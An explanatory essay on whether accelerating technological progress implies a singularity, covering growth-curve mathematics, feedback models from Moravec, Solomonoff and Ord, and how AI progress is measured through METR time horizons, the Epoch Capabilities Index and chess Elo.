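# Does Accelerating Progress Imply a Singularity, or Does Progress Move From One Growth Curve to the Next?

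## What do acceleration, growth rate and singularity mean?

A technological singularity is a predicted period of change so fast or so deep that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Those who expect one usually argue that better technology helps people build still better technology, so progress keeps speeding up, and they extrapolate from that acceleration. Their opponents answer that improvement in every technology eventually slows and that progress continues only when a new technology starts improving quickly, so the record looks like a chain of S-curves or a staircase.

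"Accelerating" can mean at least two things in this dispute, and a quantity can do one of them without the other.

### Level, rate of change and relative growth rate

Take a library that owns 100,000 books. A year later it owns 120,000, then 142,000, then 166,000, then 192,000. The number of books on the shelves is the level. The rate of change is the number of books the library adds in a year: 20,000, then 22,000, 24,000 and 26,000. Those additions themselves grow by 2,000 a year, and that figure is the second derivative, or acceleration: the rate at which the rate of change itself changes. (Strictly, a second derivative belongs to a smooth curve. With yearly figures, the difference between successive differences does the same job.)

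So the library is accelerating. But its relative growth rate, which is the rate of change divided by the current level, falls every year, from 20% to 18.3%, 16.9% and 15.7%. Someone could correctly describe the collection's growth as faster than ever or as slowing, depending on whether they meant the absolute or the relative rate.

Acceleration means only that x″, the second derivative of the level x, is above zero. The relative growth rate is x′/x, where x′ is the level's rate of change. Differentiating x′/x shows that it rises only when x″ times x exceeds the square of x′. When the library owns 120,000 books, the product is 240 million and the square is about 441 million, so the relative growth rate is falling. Keeping the percentage steady takes more acceleration as the level rises. To hold its growth at 20%, the library would have had to add 24,000 books in the second year, 28,800 in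 the third and 34,560 in the fourth.

Graphs can show either kind of speeding up. On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, and a curve that bends upward shows acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope on this scale is the relative growth rate, and the curve bends upward only when that rate is rising.

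### Six kinds of growth

The curves below all start from a level of 1, with t for time.

| Growth | Formula | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | Straight line | Bends over, ever flatter |
| Quadratic | 1 + t² | Bends upward | Steepens until t = 1, then ever flatter |
| Exponential | 2^t | Bends upward, ever steeper | Straight line |
| Doubly exponential | 2^(2^t) ÷ 2 | Bends upward, far more sharply | Bends upward; the curve is itself an exponential |
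| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t/10) | Long shallow rise, then vertical at t = 10 | Bends upward, vertical at t = 10 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)) | Bends upward, then levels off at the ceiling K | Nearly straight at first, then bends over to flat |

Exponential growth is growth at a constant relative rate, so its doubling time never changes; at 10% a year, a quantity doubles about every 7.3 years. Growth that eventually overtakes every exponential is called super-exponential, and the table gives two examples. One is doubly exponential growth, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil described in his "law of accelerating returns". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg reports Kurzweil's idea that more effective technology attracts more resources, and the rate of exponential growth then itself grows exponentially. The doubly exponential curve in the table reaches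 a 308-digit number at t = 10, but it remains finite at every later date.

In hyperbolic growth, the relative growth rate rises in proportion to the level. Along the hyperbola in the table, it is always a tenth of the level. The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next takes 2.5 and the one after that 1.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 10 units.

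Three of these curves, side by side, show how little the level reveals about what is coming.

| t | Quadratic, 1 + t² | Exponential, 2^t | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 37 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 99 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 101 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | infinite |

All three accelerate the whole way. At t = 9 the hyperbola looks the least impressive by a wide margin, and yet it is the only one that becomes infinite at t = 10. If the unit of time is a year, it passes the exponential less than four days before the end of the tenth year. The relative growth rates give better warning. At t = 9 the quadratic is growing at 22% a year and slowing, the exponential at a steady 69%, and the hyperbola at 100% and rising. (These are rates at an instant. A steady 69% doubles the level in a year because the growth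 compounds.)

The logistic curve also accelerates for a while. Sandberg applies it to knowledge, arguing that if the universe holds only so many useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find and makes the next one harder. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the level nears the ceiling. The curve switches from accelerating to decelerating at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 and the level starts at 1, at first doubling about once a year. At t = 9 the level is 339 and growth is still accelerating. The curve passes its inflection point just before t = 10. By t = 15 the level is 970, while an exponential that started at 1 and kept doubling every year would have reached 32,768.

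This S-curve accelerates throughout its first nine years. Its relative growth rate falls from the start, but by the time the level has grown tenfold, the rate has fallen by only about 1%, and real data are rarely clean enough to show such a small drop.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a mathematical model's value becomes infinite, such as t = 10 on the hyperbola. The technological singularity is a claim about history, and its best-known proponents did not derive it from a model whose value becomes infinite.

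The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to him, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile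 enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the term popular. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is from a 1983 magazine piece in which he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, impenetrable to anyone looking in from outside. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the event as "a point where our models must be discarded". He expected greater-than-human minds to drive progress much faster and to create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, and he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took von Neumann's idea to concern ordinary progress becoming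 very fast, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in his survey of the literature. They include accelerating change, Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's limit on prediction. Another is the inflection point of a great logistic curve, where acceleration ends. Sandberg also lists infinite progress in finite time, but remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the shared word has led critics to assume that every version needs a mathematical infinity and to dismiss them all as unphysical.

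Either meaning can apply without the other. The economist Michael Kremer modelled human population on the assumption that more people produce more ideas and that better technology feeds more people. His equations give a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, but they don't involve superhuman machines. Sandberg sketches a case in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line. The line starts far below the human level, where observers barely notice its progress, then eventually crosses the narrow human range and keeps going. That could be a singularity in Vinge's sense without any acceleration.

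A model that runs to infinity may still be informative. Sandberg quotes a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat such infinities as idealisations that never occur in nature but that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On that reading, the hyperbola can describe the approach to the transition quite well and then stop applying somewhere before t = 10. Acceleration alone is not enough to make an equation reach infinity at a finite date.

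### Two measures of AI progress

To ask whether AI is accelerating, one needs a quantity to follow. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. To build it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mainly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script; an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length (for the rest the researchers estimated it). Each AI then tried each task about eight times. The researchers fitted the results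 with

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon thus describes how hard a task the AI can manage. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes that, on tasks of roughly that length, always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The measure is least reliable for the longest tasks. After the revision in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026),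 the set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. By May 2026 it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time a task takes a person is also an inconsistent measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

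The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, cannot tell a bad model from a dreadful one, since both score 0%, or a good one from an excellent one, since both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that each benchmark is useful only briefly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 benchmarks together, using scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, with

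expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on a benchmark with a shallow slope and about 13 on an equally difficult one with a steep slope. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

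The ECI has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A percentage growth rate of the ECI is therefore meaningless, but a change in its slope over time does indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched, so linear growth in the ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

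## Does acceleration by itself imply a singularity?

The argument from acceleration to a singularity has three steps:

1. Technology feeds on itself, because better technology helps people build still better technology.
2. So technological change keeps getting faster. In mathematical terms, its second derivative is positive.
3. So a singularity lies ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, took the first two steps in a blog post of 7 September 2007. He offered them as the strongest version of Kurzweil's theory, since a curve need not be smooth or exponential to have a positive second derivative. He concluded only that people should expect more change in the future than they have seen in the past, and did not take the third step in that post. *[SEQ RERUN] Why is the Future So Absurd?*, a later LessWrong thread, words his conclusion as "the future will be stranger than we think". A commenter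 on the post replied, in what he called a nitpick, that progress merely quadratic in time would also have a positive second derivative.

This objection refutes step 3. The quadratic 1 + t² accelerates forever, yet after a thousand years it is growing at only about 0.2% a year. Requiring all the higher derivatives to be positive too doesn't fix the step, because a growing exponential meets that requirement and is still finite at every date.

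Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 either. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. Investing part of his earnings has raised his income, but only once. His total earnings after t years are $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, which is a slightly steeper straight line. If he had held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would have grown exponentially at 4% a year. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that several growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. The result therefore depends on how strong the feedback is and whether it continues.

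### The strength of the feedback

Economists commonly describe feedback of this kind with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the level of technology, k sets the pace and the exponent r measures how much a higher level speeds up further progress. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. If r is 0, the level makes no difference to the speed; if r is 1, twice the level gives twice the speed; if r is 2, it gives four times the speed.

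Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, which is rk²A^(2r−1). This is positive whenever r is above zero. For r other than 1, and a starting level of 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r−1)).

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. When r is below 1, the bracket grows and A stays finite. The table shows the results for k = 0.1, with time in years.

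| r | A(t) | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 99 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + t/5) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 | None |
| 0 | 1 + t/10 | 2 | 6 | 10.9 | None |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/20)² | 2.25 | 12.3 | 35 | None |
| 1 | e^(t/10) | 2.7 | 148 | 19,930 | None |
| 1.1 | (1 − t/100)^(−10) | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10^20 | At 100 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t/10) | Infinite | | | At 10 years |

So growth accelerates whenever r is above 0, but it leads to a singularity only if r is above 1. If r is above 0 but no greater than 1, growth reinforces itself and accelerates forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. The commenter's quadratic growth is an example, with r = 0.5.

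An exponent of r = 1.1 is hard to tell from r = 1. If both curves start at the same level and initially grow at 10% a year, each doubling takes 6.9 years with r = 1. With r = 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, each later one is about 7% shorter than the one before, and the level reaches infinity after 100 years. But the two levels differ by only about 5% after ten years, and the r = 1.1 curve has to grow a thousandfold before its relative growth rate reaches 20% a year.

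The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) came upon this boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* by varying how computer speed V depends on the world's knowledge W. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. Moravec suspected that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried progressively weaker relationships. V = W² still produced a singularity, but V = W produced only ordinary exponential growth. He could not at first find where between the two the singularity disappeared.

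Four years later, Moravec (2003) solved the power-law equation exactly in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. An exponent closer to 1 only delays the singularity.

The exponent in such a model combines several effects, and some of them work against acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for research by the economist Charles Jones:

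dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, there can be no singularity, because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1. If β is above 1, their progress slows down even though they use better technology than before.

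Now suppose that AI does the research and that A is the efficiency with which it uses computing power. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to the work. Putting that into Jones's equation and holding C constant raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. Even with AI improving AI, the outcome depends on λ and β. If λ is 0.5, for example, progress slows down when β is above 1.5, accelerates without a singularity when β is between 0.5 and 1.5, and reaches a singularity when β is below 0.5.

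### A test for any kind of feedback

The power law has a peculiarity that can mislead people who use nothing else. Within it, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, so the two look like the same thing. Ord therefore lets the speed of progress be any function of the level that stays positive:

dA/dt = f(A).

At level A, progress moves at speed f(A), so a further small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times all the way from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which the level becomes infinite:

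t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

A singularity occurs only if the integral is finite, and the integral's value gives its date. Otherwise there is no singularity, however steep the curve becomes. Starting from A = 1, the integral is 10 for f(A) = 0.1A² and 100 for f(A) = 0.1A^1.1, as in the table. For f(A) = 0.1A, the time needed to reach level A is ten times the natural logarithm of A, which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.

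Ord's most instructive case is f(A) = A log A. The speed now rises more than in proportion to the level, so growth is super-exponential. The integral of 1/(A log A), however, is log(log A). That is only about 3 when A is a billion, but it does increase without limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, which is doubly exponential growth. (The starting level must be above 1. At exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and nothing ever happens.)

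Moravec had used a variant, A(1 + log A), that can start from 1. At the same pace as the curves in the table, k = 0.1, this variant is ahead of the power law with r = 1.1 for almost the whole first century, even though only the power law has a singularity. After 50 years the power-law curve has reached 1,024 and Moravec's has reached a number with 65 digits, a gap too large to have any physical meaning. After 99 years the two figures have 21 digits and 8,656 digits. At 100 years the power-law curve is infinite, while Moravec's is still finite, with 9,566 digits. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast things would change for people living through it.

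The second-derivative argument still fails if we also require f itself to curve upwards, so that each rise in the level adds more to the speed than the last. A log A curves upwards everywhere but doesn't produce a singularity. Ord shows that such curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a singularity depends on the whole integral, so a weak stretch of f can be made up for elsewhere.

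The gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations of this type. Moravec found that squaring the factor 1 + log A brings the singularity back. Still, a process could fall in the gap for an understandable reason. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers at work, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form for much the same reason. Ord thinks it is plausible but fragile, since the process could easily leave the gap if ideas get harder to find.

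A growth rate that keeps rising does not by itself imply a singularity either. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Ord remarks that readers of the economics-inspired literature might take this for hyperbolic growth. But if we treat the percentages as continuous rates, so that the relative growth rate is 0.1t per month after t months, the measure reaches e^(0.05t²) times its starting level. That is about 1,300 times after one year and 3 trillion times after two, but it is finite at every date. If A is the level relative to the start, it grows at a speed proportional to A times the square root of log A, which is weaker feedback than A log A.

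### Each round of feedback takes time

All these equations assume that an improvement starts speeding up further improvement the instant it exists. Real feedback works in rounds. Someone has to design a chip, manufacture it and put it to use before it helps anyone design the next one. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are usually too short to matter in audio, but in AI development they can last for months or years.

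Counting in rounds changes the mathematics. Let A_n be the level after n rounds, so that

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If growth under f(A) = 0.1A², the case that reached infinity after ten years, happens in one-year rounds, the level goes from 1 to 1.1, then 1.22, then 1.37. At ten years, when the smooth curve was infinite, it is 6.1. It is about 16,000 at 15 years and about 26 million at 16. Growth becomes doubly exponential, but the level stays finite at every point in time, so there is no singularity.

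No choice of f can restore the singularity as long as the rounds have a fixed length, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time, the time one round takes, to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no upper limit, and only about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

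Ord states the result as a theorem. Write T_n for the length of the nth round. Then the level has a singularity if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- A_n grows without bound.

The proof is short. If the sum of the times is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the level at that date is finite. If A_n has an upper bound, the level never exceeds that bound, even after infinitely many rounds. If the sum is finite and A_n has no upper bound, all the rounds finish within a finite time, and the level exceeds every finite number along the way.

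A process that fails one condition has no singularity, however strongly it meets the other. Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the division is between processes that have a singularity and those that don't. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to the level. By the theorem, only the second process has a singularity.

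Anyone living through these two processes would call the first one the explosion, even though the second has the singularity. Starting from 1, the first process reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after 25 months a number with 620 digits. The second reaches its singularity after about 100.6 years, but at 99 years it has only just passed 400, and getting that far takes more rounds than there are atoms in the observable universe.

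Growth is super-exponential when its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero as well. In the example with yearly rounds, the level multiplies more than 1,600-fold between the fifteenth and sixteenth years, which is a doubling about every five weeks. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but each round still takes a year, so there is no singularity.

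Research may not proceed in separate rounds, since many projects overlap and their results arrive continually. Ord also considers a smooth model with a delay, in which the current speed of progress depends on the level a fixed time ago. Over any period as long as the delay, the speed depends only on past levels, which are finite, so the level can rise only a finite amount before the next period begins. The delay therefore rules out a singularity, and the staircase is just a convenient way to describe the delay.

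### Doublings that take half as long each time

The best-known route to a singularity does satisfy both conditions. Suppose that AI does the work of making computers faster, and runs on those computers. Once computers double in speed, the AI researchers think twice as fast and need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and

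2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

After four years the speed is infinite. This is Ord's simplified version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting people and machines, with 1 as its size when only people belong to it. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Money goes into artificial researchers at a steady rate R, so

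dc/dt = Rx,

and the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = ac.

Solomonoff chose the constant a so that a dollar's worth of computing power doubles every four years when c is 1. A community twice as large would then halve that time to two years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the c², the model behaves like the power law with r = 2 once the community is large, and it reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If a year's spending at the initial prices could buy machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. The wait depends surprisingly little on spending, since a hundredfold cut makes it less than five times as long.

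Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid before that point. He was most doubtful of the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. So far they had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integrated circuits. For the 11-year case, he thought that "infinity is a bit high" but that a hundredfold increase was very likely.

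In Yudkowsky's version, human researchers live as software on the chips they design, and he assumes that chip speed doubles after every 18 months of the researchers' own working time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second takes nine, and so on, so the singularity comes after three years. He calls the scenario unrealistic and says that known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time. He also considers what happens if the research gets stuck. Researchers running a thousand times faster could do the ten years of thinking needed for a breakthrough in less than four days, but this would speed up the breakthrough as much only if thinking is the bottleneck. Otherwise, experiments, factories and deliveries would also have to speed up a thousandfold, and Yudkowsky simply assumes that robotics keeps pace.

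Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because building and installing new hardware takes at least that long. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. The first four are over after three years and nine months, when the level is 16. From then on the level multiplies by 16 every year. It is 32 at four years, when the original series became infinite, 512 at five years and about 537 million at ten. On a logarithmic scale, the line curves upwards for less than four years and is straight after that, which means that growth has become exponential, though still very fast.

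(In this example every round brings exactly one doubling, so the floor applies to the generation time as well. If the gain per round kept growing, three-month rounds would still allow super-exponential growth, but no singularity. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would settle into a straight line.)

Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. Some feedback loops in AI development take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops also complete.

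A floor prevents growth from reaching infinity, but progress can still be fast. A capability that grows sixteenfold every year could well cause a technological singularity in Vinge's sense, with change too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Ord adds that AI could make research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made everything run ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

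### What observation can and cannot settle

Ord argues that researchers can't tell whether a singularity is coming by measuring how progress responds to the level of technology. Climbing through any finite range of levels takes a finite time, so whether the integral converges depends on the levels beyond the range that people have observed.

Suppose that researchers follow a technology from level 1 to level 1,000 and find that its level, A, grows at exactly 0.1A² per year throughout. If that rule continues to hold, A becomes infinite ten years after the start. If A instead grows at 100A per year from level 1,000 upwards, growth becomes exponential, with A doubling every two and a half days, and there is no singularity. The two histories are identical until less than four days before the ten-year mark. Conversely, a process could follow an exponential for as long as anyone has watched it and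 then enter a range where the feedback is stronger.

Ord still sees some use in measurement. In the power law, r is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage by which speed rises for each 1% rise in the level. He counts an elasticity above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. To track generation times, he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their training rounds take. But near r = 1, small differences in the exponent lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI capability are rough. After ten years, the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by 5%, which nobody could reliably detect. The scale used to measure capability also matters, because changing it can turn an exponential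 into a straight line.

Some economists reject the model because it reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg describes work on the growth of knowledge that accepts only equations in which this never happens, which excludes every exponent above 1 regardless of the data. He objects that an infinity only marks the limits of a model, as it does in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which physicists rely on outside those limits. He thinks models should be judged by how well they fit the past and present.

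Ord adds that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover a huge range of capability. With r = 2 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year, the hyperbola reaches infinity after ten years. If a technology follows it to a thousand times its starting level and then stops improving, the hyperbola is accurate for all but the last four days of those ten years. An exponential with the same initial rate would reach only 2.7 times the starting level in that time.

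## Does the answer depend on how progress is measured?

Changing the scale can make acceleration disappear, or even turn it into deceleration, without any change in what is being measured. A quantity that doubles every year, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, is accelerating, but its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 every year. In an example from Ord, a score that rises as t^10 accelerates steeply, while its logarithm rises as 10 log t, which keeps slowing down.

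If A is the old measure and B = g(A) the new one, then

B″ = g′(A) × A″ + g″(A) × (A′)².

The last term comes from the bend in the new scale. A logarithm bends downwards, so the term subtracts from the acceleration, and a scale that bends down enough can turn acceleration into deceleration. Any smooth curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line on some scale. This causes little trouble with books in a library, because everyone agrees on how to count them, but there is no agreed unit for AI capability.

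### One chess record, three curves

A chess player's Elo rating is, as Ord explains, based on the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo scale takes the logarithm of this strength and scales it so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

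Take a chess program that starts 800 points behind a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Elo gap | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and follows an S-curve when measured by the share of games won. Ord complains that some papers contrast chess with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called the progress in chess exponential.

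Odds have a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating every opponent, so odds may seem the more natural choice. In *General capability*, an essay arguing that AI capability has no good y-axis, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that being good at chess is the same as having good odds. The best programs never lose to a person, so their odds against people are practically infinite, yet few players would call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding superhuman moves, but mostly by never making a clear mistake. Against each other they would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger.

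### What one more point is worth

Lewis compares measuring progress to measuring temperature. Going from 20°C to 30°C is the same amount of warming as going from 30°C to 40°C, so it makes sense to ask whether warming has sped up. "Twice as hot" makes sense only in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Likewise, a claim that capability is accelerating needs a scale with equal steps, and a percentage growth rate also needs a true zero.

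As a count of correct answers, a benchmark percentage has both, so a score that goes from 10% to 11%, 13% and 20% is accelerating. But a pupil who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how the choice of questions affects the score. If a thousand questions are all about equally hard, the score responds strongly to small differences in ability near that difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the score covers a wider range of ability but is noisier, because there are few questions at each level. So a score can start rising faster merely because a model has reached the level where most of the questions are.

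The ECI is meant to remove this distortion. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equal steps come from the logistic function that Epoch AI fits to the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis objects that other functions could fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently.

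He thinks this particular choice matters little, since plotting each model's rank instead of its ECI gives much the same picture (the two have a correlation of about 0.97). But rank is a bad measure of capability because it depends on how many models are released. A company that makes a hundred small upgrades raises the top rank by a hundred, even if it could have reached the same capability with one release and raised the top rank by only one.

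Lewis worries more about how benchmarks and models develop together. Designers create new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, the scores could still make progress look steady. The ECI's statistical model can correct for this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

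The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats it as a direct measure of capability, and concludes from horizons doubling every seven months that AI becomes "over three times more capable each year" and will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Lewis points out that, oddly, this reading makes a single model update a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That model had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 719.

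He suggests that the exponential may come from how people work. As a task gets harder relative to someone's ability, the time they need rises exponentially. Research on human test-takers supports this. Their completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and greater ability divides the time by a constant factor. Each equal step in difficulty would then multiply the time by the same factor, so the logarithm of the horizon would be the better measure of capability.

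This would explain why linear growth in the ECI has gone together with exponential growth in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores C, on the scale they used before the ECI, with METR's horizons and found that

time horizon ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The leading models were gaining about 0.55 units of C a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. But Lewis does not insist on the logarithm. Our eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and our intuitions about ability may be compressed in the same way.

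### Two measures that sped up together

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. Lewis suspects that the same measurement flaw could have produced both accelerations, in which case neither would confirm the other.

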